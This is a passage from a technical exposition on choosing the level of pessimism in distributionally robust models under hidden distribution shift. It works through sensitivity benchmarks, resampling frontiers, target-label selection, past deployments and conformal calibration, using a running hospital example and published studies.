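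Age explains 0.01 of the 0.07, or 14.3%, so C_Y is 0.38. It raises the mean squared density ratio by 36%, so C_D is 0.6. The correlation is 1, because older patients have both the higher losses and the higher ratios. The product of these three values is about 0.227. Multiplying it by σν with age hidden gives 0.06, which is exactly the error from ignoring age.

If frailty is as strong as age, k is 0.227 and the bound for the model that includes age is 0.26 + 0.227 × 0.286, or about 0.325. If half of the target's older patients are frail, the true k is 0.28 and the true target error is 0.34, so a multiple of 1 is slightly too low. A multiple of 1.5 gives a bound of 0.36, which is above the true error.

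A share of the unexplained variation means something different once age is in the model. The 0.01 that age explained was 14.3% of what was left without it, but 0.01 is 16.7% of what is left with it. If b is the benchmark's share and the hidden variable explains m times as much variation, its share is

$$\frac{m\,b}{1-b},$$

provided that it is uncorrelated with the recorded variables. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, build corrections of this kind into formal bounds for linear regression. They warn against simply comparing a hidden variable with the published statistics of a recorded one. Confounding distorts those statistics, even if the hidden variable has nothing to do with the recorded one.

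Selection can cause a similar distortion under distribution shift. Suppose age and frailty are unrelated in a town, but the local hospital mostly admits people who are old or frail. Age and frailty are then negatively correlated among its patients, and part of age's apparent effect there is due to frailty.

Oster's 2019 method measures something different in the same exercise. *Sensitivity Analysis and Robustness Checks* describes it as using changes in a coefficient and in R², the share of variation explained, as evidence about the bias that hidden variables could still cause. In a rough equivalent for target error, age explains 14.3% of the variation in loss and moves the estimate by 0.06. If hidden variables explained all the remaining variation and moved the estimate at the same rate, they would add 0.36, taking it to 0.62, above the highest possible error of 0.50. If age and the hidden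 variables together could explain at most 20% of the variation, the hidden variables would add only 0.024. The analyst also has to choose that ceiling, and the result depends heavily on it.

### Choosing what to hide

A benchmark needs an argument that hidden variables are no stronger than the observed variable the analyst leaves out. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a study of whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's attitudes towards peace. The attackers had almost no information about whom they would hit within a village, except that they singled out women for sexual violence. So one can reasonably argue that no hidden trait was more closely related to who got hurt than gender was. The same argument wouldn't work for a variable chosen only because it was in the dataset.

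Hiding one variable at a time can be misleading when several are similar, as McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) point out in *Calibrated sensitivity models*. If the hospital records both age group and date of birth, hiding either one changes nothing and gives a benchmark of zero, while hiding both gives 0.227. The analyst must also decide how to combine the results from different variables or groups. The maximum gives a wider range than the average, and McClean and colleagues regard either as defensible.

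The correlation ρ needs separate treatment. In the example it had to be 1 or −1, because hiding a single two-valued input leaves only two groups to compare. With more inputs it is usually smaller, and *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) shows how to benchmark it to tighten the bounds. But *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that ρ doesn't measure explanatory power. A hidden trait could predict both losses and density ratios as well as age does, yet its effects on the two could be correlated quite differently. The cautious option is to benchmark C_Y and C_D and leave ρ at 1. If the analyst benchmarks only the product of all three, two strong effects that happen to be uncorrelated will look harmless.

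Choosing Γ, RU regression's limit on the label density ratio, requires a benchmark, which an observed trait such as age can provide. Suppose 4% of younger patients and 12% of older ones die. With age hidden, the source death rate is 8%. Reweighting the source to match the target's age mix raises it to 10.4%, which is 1.3 times as high, so a hidden trait that shifts the death rate as much as age does would need a Γ of 1.3. If there are other inputs, the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each combination of their values and take the largest ratio.

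That maximum is hard to estimate because it may come from a handful of patients. McClean and colleagues have the same difficulty with the odds of treatment, so they estimate the maximum from a simple logistic model. A high percentile of the ratios could be used instead, which is more stable but leaves out the most affected patients. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) avoids maxima by benchmarking an R² value for the weights, which averages over everyone, as the omitted-variable limits do.

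### A richer text model as the benchmark

With text, there may be no obvious variable to hide. The inputs are often lexicon scores, and few people could say whether a missing fact about the writer matters more than the count of past-tense verbs. Lin and colleagues therefore compared two representations of the same text. They trained their models on lexicon scores, and for the stand-in long model they used MPNet, a neural network that turns a sentence into a much longer list of numbers. They used what MPNet added to the predictions to estimate what the lexicon scores left out.

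They suggest treating the existing representation as the long model and removing features from it to make a short one when no richer representation is available, as with the most capable language models.

This assumes that what MPNet adds to the lexicon is about as strong as everything the lexicon leaves out. But MPNet reads the same text, so it can help only with information the lexicon lost, not with facts that never appeared in the text, such as a website's moderation policy. An analyst who has MPNet could also train the final model on it, which would deal with the lost information directly and is better than being pessimistic about it. The benchmark would then no longer describe what the model is missing.

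Large representations also make the benchmark harder to estimate. A classifier with hundreds of inputs may separate source from target almost perfectly, which produces extreme density ratios and a huge C_D. Noise in the long loss model inflates C_Y if the analyst computes it from the squared differences between the long and short models' predictions. Computing C_Y from the drop in prediction error on held-out data instead biases it downward, as long as the short model is accurate. Computing C_Y both ways is useful because a wide gap between the two estimates means that the benchmark is mostly noise.

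A level copied from another dataset can be far from the best one, since the best levels for EmoBank and the hate speech data differed by a factor of 13.

### Do hidden variables resemble recorded ones?

*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) cautions that benchmarking can't rule out a hidden variable stronger than anything in the records. One reply is that people tend to record what matters. Doctors, for example, write down age and diagnoses because these predict outcomes, so a trait nobody wrote down is probably weaker.

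I'd expect that to hold for patients' traits more often than for a hospital's habits.

Every patient at the source hospital went through the same testing policy, so hiding a variable in that hospital's records would not imitate a change of policy. With data from many hospitals, the analyst can also hide variables that describe the hospital, such as size or staffing. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* benchmarks hospital-level variables separately from patient-level ones.

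McClean and colleagues' own answer is to put the comparison into the assumption itself:

$$\text{hidden confounding}\;\le\; m\times\text{measured confounding}.$$

Readers can then argue about whether m should be 1 or 3, which is easier than arguing about whether k should be 0.2 or 0.6. The approach can still be abused, as McClean and colleagues acknowledge, because a weak benchmark variable makes any given amount of hidden confounding look like a large multiple. Naming and justifying the benchmark variables before training reduces this risk.

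Correlation between hidden and recorded variables causes a more technical problem. The formula above for converting a benchmark's share assumes there is none, but frailty in the hospital example occurs only among older patients. Basu (2023), in *Covariate Benchmarking for Sensitivity Analysis*, shows that without this assumption the formula for linear regression no longer gives an upper limit. It gives only a lower one, which is the original value multiplied by

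$$\frac{(1-|r|)^2}{1-r^2},$$

where r is the correlation between the hidden variable and the benchmark, given the other recorded variables. At a correlation of 0.5, the lower limit is a third of the original value, and the true strength could be anywhere above it.

*Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2022) develops a regression method that allows hidden variables to be correlated with observed ones. Alternatively, the analyst can compare only what each variable adds to the rest. C_Y and C_D already measure hidden variables this way, so the mathematics still works. The judgement is harder, though, because the analyst has to say how much frailty would add when a patient's age is already known, which is less intuitive than how much frailty matters overall.

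Benchmarks also carry estimation error. Using data on 5,000 births in Pennsylvania, McClean and colleagues estimated that a mother's smoking lowered birth weight by 272 grams (95% confidence interval 184 to 360). Leaving out the parents' education, the strongest recorded confounder, changed the estimate by 47 grams, with a confidence interval of 0 to 118. Dividing 272 by 47 suggests that hidden confounding would have to be almost six times as strong as education to explain away the effect. If the true benchmark were 118 grams, a little over twice as strong would be enough.

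When McClean and colleagues allowed for sampling error in both the estimated effect and the benchmark, the effect lost statistical significance at a multiple of about 3. Ignoring the benchmark's error overstated robustness at multiples above 2 but could understate it at multiples below 2, where the two errors partly cancelled out. Their theory covers estimates of average treatment effects, and they leave the extension to covariate shift for future work. For a trained model, the analyst can at least repeat the whole benchmarking procedure on resampled data and make the range of levels wide enough to include most of the results.

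### Covariate shift as a guide to hidden shift

Benchmarking considers the variables one group at a time. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), by Ying Jin, Naoki Egami and Dominik Rothenhäusler, instead measures how far the recorded variables have shifted overall and tests whether the hidden shift tends to be larger. The evidence comes from large replication projects in which many sites ran the same experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites testing 25 hypotheses.

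For each pair of sites, the method works as follows:

1. Measure how much of the difference in results comes from differences in the participants' recorded characteristics.
2. Treat the rest of the difference as hidden, or conditional, shift.
3. Standardise both parts, so that they are in comparable units.
4. Assume that at a new site the hidden part will be no larger than the recorded part, in either direction, and widen the interval around the reweighted estimate accordingly.

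Reweighting alone often failed to account for the differences between sites, but the standardised hidden shift was usually no larger than the standardised covariate shift. Intervals that assume this limit reached the intended 95% coverage in most cases and were much narrower than worst-case intervals from a Kullback–Leibler ball, a type of f-divergence ball. The Kullback–Leibler intervals are wider because they allow for a shift entirely in the most harmful direction, which rarely happens between real sites.

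The same arithmetic can be applied to a model's loss. With g as the predicted loss, the rule would be

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_Q[g(X)]\big|\;\le\;\sigma\,\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[g(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[g(X)]\big|}{\mathrm{sd}_P(g(X))}.$$

In the hospital example, the change in age mix raises the predicted loss from 0.20 to 0.26. The predicted loss has a standard deviation of 0.10 at the source, so the standardised covariate shift is 0.6. Multiplying this by σ (about 0.245) gives an allowance of 0.147 and an upper limit of about 0.41. This limit covers the true error of 0.34 and corresponds to a k of about 0.51.

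Now suppose the target has the same age mix as the source but twice the share of frail older patients. The covariate shift is zero, so the rule allows for no hidden shift and estimates the target error at 0.20, when it is actually 0.25. Averaging the shift over many recorded variables would make this mistake less likely, but it can't help if the two hospitals differ only in something unrecorded, such as their testing policy.

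There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to prediction, which Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler treat as a problem with distinct goals. Replication sites follow a common protocol and measure outcomes in the same way, whereas hospitals differ in both respects. An experimental effect is also a difference between two groups at the same site, so anything that raises outcomes equally in both groups cancels out, but it can still change a model's loss. If every patient at the target stays a day longer, a treatment's effect on length of stay may be unchanged while every prediction is a day too short.

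The allowance in the formula depends on the model, so during training an optimiser could shrink it by finding a model whose predicted loss happens to have the same average at source and target. It is safer to calculate the allowance once, for the ordinary model, convert it to a k and keep that fixed. Covariate shift then gives a reasonable starting value when the source and target collect their data similarly, but the replication results don't show that this value is an upper limit for hospitals or websites.

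### Resampling the training data

A third approach treats the level like any other tuning parameter and studies how performance varies across resampled datasets. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, argue that the analyst should look at the variance of performance as well as its mean. Their procedure plots what they call a robust mean–variance frontier:

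1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which is a sample of the same size as the original data, taken with replacement.
2. Train on it at each level of pessimism.
3. Score each result, repeat for many bootstrap samples, and estimate the mean and variance of the reward at each level.
4. Plot the mean against the variance, and choose a level beyond which further reductions in variance cost too much.

The reasoning starts from an approximation. For an f-divergence penalty and a small level δ, the worst-case reward is roughly

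$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\delta}{2f''(1)}\mathrm{Var}(r),$$

where r is the reward, such as the negative of the loss. Ordinary training already maximises the mean, so a small step away from its solution hardly changes the mean at all. The variance has no reason to be at its minimum there, and it can fall much faster.

Gotoh and colleagues found this pattern in both of their examples. In a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer records, a pessimism level of 0.2 improved the mean log-likelihood by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%. At 0.4, the mean was about the same as with ordinary training and the variance was almost 40% lower. In a portfolio of ten assets based on only 50 months of returns, every level of pessimism lowered the mean, so tuning on the mean alone would have selected ordinary training. A level of 3 reduced the variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%.

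They also looked at the common rule of making the uncertainty set just large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio example, these levels were at the very conservative end of the frontier. The rule doesn't depend on the objective, so there is no reason to expect a conventional confidence level to give a good trade-off.

This method addresses only sampling error. It assumes that the data are independent draws from the population where the model will be used, so it can't reveal hidden shift. In the hospital example, the better model for the target depends on how many of its older patients are frail. Resampling can't show this, because about a quarter of the older patients in every bootstrap sample are frail, whatever the share at the target. On a frontier, the cautious model looks like a good trade because moving to it from the ordinary model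 raises the mean loss at the source only from 0.20 to 0.21 and cuts the variance of expected loss between patients by 46%.

The frontier still shows how much a given level of pessimism would lower the mean if there were no hidden shift. It can also show that a level is too high even without hidden shift, if the mean is falling quickly there and the variance has stopped improving.

### Reporting a range

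Since none of these procedures identifies the right level, a report on a trained model should show results for the whole plausible range and state the level at which the preferred model changes. The range should run from no hidden shift to the strongest credible benchmark times its stated multiple. At each level, the report should give the worst-case risk and the estimated error without hidden shift, so that readers can see how much the caution increases that error.

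In the hospital example, the level is again a cap on how much the frail share can change. The age mix provides a simple benchmark for this cap, since the share of older patients differs by a factor of 1.6.

| Level | Worst-case risk, ordinary model | Worst-case risk, cautious model | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden shift) | 0.260 | 0.280 | Ordinary |
| 1.33 | 0.287 | 0.287 | Either |
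| 1.6 (as large as the age shift) | 0.308 | 0.292 | Cautious |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.300 | Cautious |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.320 | Cautious |

The choice changes at a factor of 1.33. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) reports this kind of result as a minimum relative confounding strength, which is how strong a hidden variable must be, relative to a recorded one, to overturn a conclusion. On a log scale, which treats doubling and halving as equal changes, a factor of 1.33 is about 0.6 times as large as the age shift, so a hidden shift weaker than the recorded one would be enough to change the decision. If the figure had been 3, the hospital could have kept the ordinary model with some confidence.

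A similar figure can help with the decision to deploy a model at all. Suppose that the hospital won't accept an error above 0.35. The omitted-variable bound for the ordinary model reaches 0.35 at a k of about 0.315, or 1.4 times the age benchmark. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value expresses such a threshold as a single percentage r, for hidden variables that are equally strong in both respects. With ρ at 1, the conversion is

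$$k^2=\frac{r^2}{1-r},$$

which gives an r of 27%. To push the bound past 0.35, hidden variables would have to explain more than 27% of the remaining variation in loss and account for more than 27% of the mean squared long density ratio.

If the same model is preferred across the whole range, the exact level matters little. If the preferred model changes within the range, as it does here, the report should include that change and the reasons for expecting the target to fall on one side of it. For this hospital, the report should explain why its older patients are likely to be frailer than those at the source. A wide range does not justify training at its top, because the cautious model is worse whenever the frail share is below a third.

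## Setting the level with target labels or past deployments

Outcomes from the target depend on the hidden shift, so even a small labelled sample contains information that no amount of source data can supply. The analyst can use this sample to choose between models trained at different levels of pessimism, or to train a better model directly. If the target has no labels yet, the analyst can sometimes use outcomes from earlier deployments instead.

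### Comparing models on a target sample

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train models at several levels, including one with no pessimism.
2. Draw a random sample of target cases and obtain their outcomes.
3. For each case, subtract the ordinary model's loss from each cautious model's loss.
4. Average these differences for each level and calculate a 95% interval for each average.

Subtracting losses case by case removes the difficulty that all the models share, which makes the comparison much less noisy. If the differences have a standard deviation s and the average gap is g, the interval excludes zero once the number of labels reaches about

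$$n=\Big(\frac{1.96\,s}{g}\Big)^2 .$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 0.02 requires about 2,400 labels and a gap of 0.05 requires about 380. Both figures are based on a sample gap equal to the true gap. The sample gap is smaller than the true gap about half the time, so an analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02 needs about 4,900 labels.

Two models have the same loss on any case where their predictions are identical, so those cases don't need labels. If the models disagree on only 40% of the target, about 960 labels from that part give the same precision as 2,400 from the whole.

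The sample of target labels has to be random. In a study of hospital stays, the earliest outcomes come from patients who went home quickly, so a level of pessimism chosen using those outcomes may suit only short stays.

An interval that includes zero still limits how much the choice can matter. With 600 labels, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an average difference of −0.01, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.03, so the cautious model could be better by up to 0.05 or worse by up to 0.03. The analyst might then keep a level justified on other grounds, such as benchmarking against recorded variables. Comparing only three or four levels also helps, because with many levels one is likely to look good by luck. For the same reason, the selected level's average loss on this sample probably understates its target error, and an unbiased estimate requires new labels.

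### When to train on the labels instead

In the recovery example, if the rate falls from 80% at the source to 70% at the target, ordinary training has an excess error of 0.01, and setting the level to 1.5 removes that error. An analyst needs about 320 target labels to show, with a 95% interval, that this level beats ordinary training. But the analyst could instead ignore the source and use the recovery rate observed in n target labels as the prediction, with an expected excess error of 0.21/n. This matches ordinary training with 21 labels, and its expected excess error is below 0.001 with 320.

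Choosing the level can take fewer labels than estimating each rate when the model has to make many different predictions. Suppose it predicts recovery for 200 groups, and the recovery rate falls from 80% to 70% in each. Estimating every rate separately would take 21 labels per group, or 4,200 in total, just to match ordinary training. About 320 labels spread across the groups would be enough to choose the level, because it is a single number and labels from every group help determine it.

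A compromise is to keep the source model and use the target labels to refit only one or two numbers, such as a constant added to every predicted log-odds. If the rate has fallen equally in all groups, a few dozen labels are enough to estimate that constant fairly well. Unlike a higher sensitivity level, this correction can move predictions away from 50%. The analyst can fit it on half of the labels and compare the corrected model with the cautious ones on the other half.

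With plenty of labels, training on the target is usually better, as it was in Sahoo and colleagues' hidden-trait simulation.

### Choosing a treatment rule with 50 patients

Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, tested how well a very small target sample can set the level. Their rules assign one of two treatments using a linear function of a patient's recorded traits. The uncertainty set contains every patient mix whose density ratio has a root mean square of at most c, so setting c = 1 gives ordinary training. They trained rules at many values of c and used 50 patients from the target to choose among them.

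In the paper's opening example, two traits have different averages at the target, and each rule is judged by how much of the best linear rule's benefit it loses. At a fixed level of 20, the cautious rule ranged from 37.4 percentage points worse than the ordinary rule to 85.3 points better, depending on the target. Choosing the level using data from 50 randomised patients at each target prevented nearly all the harm and preserved most of the gain, with results ranging from 1.7 points worse to 82.4 points better.

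This worked because the rules differed greatly in quality. By the formula above, 50 cases are enough to detect a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations, but many hospital prediction models differ by less than that.

Mo and colleagues also tried choosing the level without target outcomes. They used the recorded traits of 50 target patients and predicted the treatment effects with a model fitted to the source data. The table compares the two approaches in two simulations, one with a shift in recorded traits and one with a shift in the share of a hidden subgroup. Higher values are better, and values are comparable only within a row.

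| Target | Best linear rule | Ordinary rule | Level chosen with outcomes | Level chosen with traits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traits unchanged | 0.994 | 0.944 | 0.837 | 0.921 |
| Two recorded traits shifted strongly | 9.270 | 1.567 | 8.371 | 8.459 |
| Hidden subgroup 75%, as at the source | 1.545 | 1.535 | 1.520 | 1.534 |
| Hidden subgroup 10% | 1.665 | 1.143 | 1.267 | 1.160 |

When only the recorded traits shifted, choosing the level without outcomes worked slightly better than choosing it with 50 individual outcomes, because those outcomes are noisy. When the hidden subgroup shrank to 10%, choosing without outcomes achieved only about 3% of the possible improvement over the ordinary rule, compared with 24% for choosing with outcomes. The source model's predicted treatment effects were wrong for the new population, and this could not be detected from the patients' traits. Choosing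 with outcomes still missed most of the possible improvement, partly because the uncertainty set covers changes in recorded traits rather than in treatment effects. With no shift, the 50 noisy outcomes often led to an unnecessarily high level, which lowered the rule's value by 11%.

Mo and colleagues then used data from ACTG 175, a trial of HIV treatments in which only 368 of the 2,139 patients were women. They compared two of the treatments, with women as the target population. They trained on 651 patients, including 108 women, used 50 other women to choose the level and tested on the remaining 22, repeating this for 1,500 random splits. The outcome was the change in CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per cubic millimetre of blood after about 20 weeks. The average gain was 10.6 with the ordinary rule, 11.8 with the level chosen using outcomes and 11.2 with the level chosen using traits. The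 best fixed level gave 13.9, but this figure is somewhat too high because the researchers used the test results to identify that level.

Fifty outcomes captured about a third of the apparent gain. Mo and colleagues suggest that a few extreme CD4 changes made the averages unreliable. An analyst with outcomes like these needs more labels than the simulations imply.

### Inferring the level from measured target error

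Target labels can also show how strong the omitted variables were for a particular model. Lin and colleagues do this by raising the level until the omitted-variable bound equals the measured target error. In the earlier notation, the inferred level is

$$\hat k=\frac{\text{measured target error}-L_{\text{short}}}{\sigma\,\nu}.$$

In the hospital example, the ordinary model's target error is 0.34, the doubly robust estimate is 0.26 and σν is 0.286, so the inferred level is 0.28. But the measurement is noisy. If the target error is measured on 400 patients whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the level runs from about 0.18 to 0.38.

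Lin and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, solving mathematics problems. The source was MATH, a collection of problems from high-school competitions, and the two targets were altered versions of those problems. MATH-P-Simple changes surface details such as the numbers, while MATH-P-Hard changes the reasoning a problem requires. The researchers expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training but not the altered ones.

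To predict the losses and density ratios, they represented each problem as a list of numbers. They tried producing these numbers with two word lexicons (LIWC and Empath), three older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM) and GPT-4.1 itself. GPT-4.1 solved the problems in every case, so only the information used to predict its performance varied.

The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both targets, and more so for MATH-P-Hard than for MATH-P-Simple. The inferred level was also much larger for MATH-P-Hard with every representation. The representations gave similar levels for MATH-P-Simple but differed more for MATH-P-Hard, where GPT-4.1's own representation gave the narrowest range and the lowest upper end.

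Lin and colleagues explain this result with the mean squared density ratio, ν², which is 1 if the representation shows no difference between source and target. On the hard problems, ν² was close to 1 for most other representations but much larger for GPT-4.1. They conclude that GPT-4.1 captured a change in the problems that the others largely did not. Empath was the lexicon with the large negative estimate, so its very wide range of inferred levels probably reflects failed density ratios more than what the lexicon leaves out.

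The same problem affects the other representations to a lesser degree. The formula treats the whole gap between estimated and measured error as the effect of omitted variables, even if part of the gap comes from poor estimates of the density ratios or losses. With the faulty density ratios and loss predictions described earlier, the hospital would infer a level of 0.37 instead of 0.28, although the hidden shift is the same.

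A larger ν² also lowers the inferred level, even if the gap and σ stay the same. With a gap of 0.2 and a σ of 0.4, the level is 0.5 when ν² is 1 and 0.25 when ν² is 4. GPT-4.1's low level may reflect a better understanding of the problems, as Lin and colleagues suggest, but a classifier that overfits a long list of inputs can also produce a large ν², and so a low level. Comparing the unexplained gaps as well as the inferred levels would help separate these explanations.

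### Why the inferred level may not train the best model

The inferred level is specific to the model whose error the analyst measured. In the hospital example, the cautious model has a doubly robust estimate of 0.28 and a target error of 0.30. If σ is the same for both models, the cautious model's inferred level is 0.07, a quarter of the ordinary model's 0.28. The levels differ, even though the hospital and the hidden shift are the same, because frailty affects the cautious model's losses less.

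The level of pessimism that makes a bound equal the measured error also isn't necessarily the level that minimises that error. In the recovery example, a model trained at the lowest level that covers a target rate of 90% does worse at that rate than one trained the ordinary way.

An analyst with enough target labels to infer a level can use them to compare models directly, so the inferred level is of little use for training at the same target. It is more useful as a record of how far a model's estimated error was from its actual error, which can help set bounds for later deployments.

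### Using past sites

An analyst with labelled data from several hospitals would naturally hold out one hospital at a time. They train on the others at each level of pessimism, test on the hospital left out, and record the losses and the level needed for the bound to cover the measured error.

Suppose the two models in the hospital example have already been tested at five hospitals, each with the same age mix as the target. We know the models' errors at each hospital, but no one recorded the frail shares shown below.

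| Hospital | Frail share of older patients | Error, ordinary model | Error, cautious model | Level k needed to cover the ordinary model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.244 | 0.276 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.276 | 0.284 | 0.06 |
| C | 35% | 0.292 | 0.288 | 0.11 |
| D | 45% | 0.324 | 0.296 | 0.22 |
| E | 60% | 0.372 | 0.308 | 0.39 |

The cautious model is better at three of the five hospitals and has a lower average error, 0.290 compared with 0.302. But the differences vary so much that a 95% interval for the cautious model's average advantage runs from −0.034 to 0.057. More patients from the same hospitals would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only five hospitals. With this much variation, it would take about 40 hospitals for the interval to exclude zero.

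The levels in the last column can also be used to choose the size of the bound for the next hospital. If the next hospital is as likely as any of the five to need the highest level, a level of 0.39 will be enough with a probability of at least 5/6. The analyst needs nine past hospitals for a 90% probability and nineteen for 95%. These probabilities hold whatever the shape of the distribution of levels.

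Using past deployments to set the level assumes that the next shift resembles earlier ones. More precisely, it assumes that the hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The assumption fails if the earlier sites were all teaching hospitals and the next is a rural clinic, or if the new hospital has begun testing every patient on admission. Sites that volunteer for early trials may also have better records and more similar patients than later sites. The analyst should compare what is known about the new hospital, including its policies, with the past ones before using their levels.

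### Using past periods and coverage

Past periods can serve the same purpose when a model stays at one site. The analyst should train only on data from before each test period, because training on later data would hide the drift the test is meant to measure.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, October 2026) uses a rule of this kind for decisions based on forecasts. The method starts with a model that predicts a full distribution of outcomes, then uses separate labelled cases to correct systematic errors in that distribution and to reshape the Wasserstein ball around it, so that a smaller ball can contain the true distribution. In most of the experiments, a coverage rule then sets the radius to the smallest value at which the worst-case risk is at least as large as the actual average loss in 90% of past batches.

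In their simulations, the rule used 500 target outcomes, in 50 batches of ten, in addition to the cases used to correct the model. The researchers recomputed the decision at each candidate radius, because a larger radius changes both the decision and its bound. If no candidate reached 90%, they kept doubling the radius until one did.

For a more realistic test, Zhou and colleagues used power-outage records from a utility in Indianapolis. They fitted the base model to data from 2014–2016, then decided each month from January 2017 to August 2024 how many hours of outage to provide for at each substation. Each month, they also adjusted a multiplier on the radius based on coverage over the previous 12 months. Coverage of 80% raised the multiplier by 1, while coverage of 100% lowered it by about 0.11, so the rule responded much more strongly to too little protection than to too much.

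Over most of the period, the corrected models had lower and steadier excess costs than standard Wasserstein methods. With an uncorrected base model, decisions became increasingly conservative. A coverage rule can compensate for an outdated model by widening the ball, but it can't correct the forecast. Updating or recalibrating the model should therefore come before setting the radius.

Coverage also depends on batch size. If there is no shift and losses have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the bound has to be about 0.42 to cover 90% of batches of ten, but only about 0.31 to cover 90% of batches of 1,000. The extra allowance for small batches covers chance variation, not hidden shift. Zhou and colleagues also point out that covering a batch's average loss doesn't mean the uncertainty set contains the target distribution. Because the rule looks for coverage, it may not find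 the radius with the lowest target error.

Related methods let the radius vary from case to case. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets it near a high quantile of past forecast errors under similar conditions and penalizes needlessly large sets. Estimating the quantile requires a long enough history of forecasts and outcomes. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that such data-driven rules adapt better than radii from general sampling-error formulas, which can be too conservative. However, it also notes that guarantees for drifting data differ from those for exchangeable data.

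### Conformal calibration

*Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, September 2026) addresses hidden differences between individual cases. Two patients with the same recorded features may have different outcome distributions because of an unrecorded trait, and each patient provides only one outcome. The method bounds the expected loss under the next patient's own distribution without estimating any of these distributions.

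It begins with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build a range that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose that the range misses 5% of outcomes. Some patients' distributions may place more than 5% of their probability outside it, but the average over patients is at most 5%. By Markov's inequality, no more than a fifth of patients can then have over 25% outside. In general, if the range misses a share γ of outcomes, the next patient's distribution Q satisfies

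$$Q(\text{outside the range})\le\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}$$

with a probability of at least 1 − α. The uncertainty set contains every distribution that meets this limit, so α takes the place of the sensitivity level, and a smaller α means more pessimism.

For example, if the range for a patient's hospital stay is one to eight days and no stay can exceed 30, an α of 0.2 allows an average stay of up to 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 30 = 13.5 days. An α of 0.1 allows an average of up to 19 days. Zhang and Zhu combine ranges of several widths to make the set less crude.

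The method needs a prediction model trained on other data, a set of labelled past cases that are exchangeable with the next case, and a separate labelled set for choosing how to weight the ranges. Patients from the source hospital alone don't meet the exchangeability condition when the target hospital differs. Taking one random patient from each of many past hospitals can avoid this problem, because each case then represents a hospital. With 19 hospitals, the narrowest range guaranteed to miss at most 5% of outcomes extends to the largest past error. The guarantee still requires the next hospital to be exchangeable with the others.

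Zhang and Zhu tested the method on a shop ordering two products when a hidden event could change demand. They set α to 0.2, so the uncertainty set should have contained the true demand distribution at least 80% of the time. It did about 95% of the time, compared with 35% for a Wasserstein ball around the average distribution. But the excess cost of its decisions was 1.32, compared with 0.85 for both the Wasserstein method and ordinary optimisation. They gave every method the exact average distribution, so errors in estimating it don't explain the difference.

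The ordinary method's estimate of its expected cost was high enough in 80% of cases, which matched the nominal target for a cost guarantee. The conformal bound was high enough in every case. For a shop that mainly wants low average costs, the ordinary decision was therefore better in this test, but the conformal bound would be more useful for judging how high costs could get.
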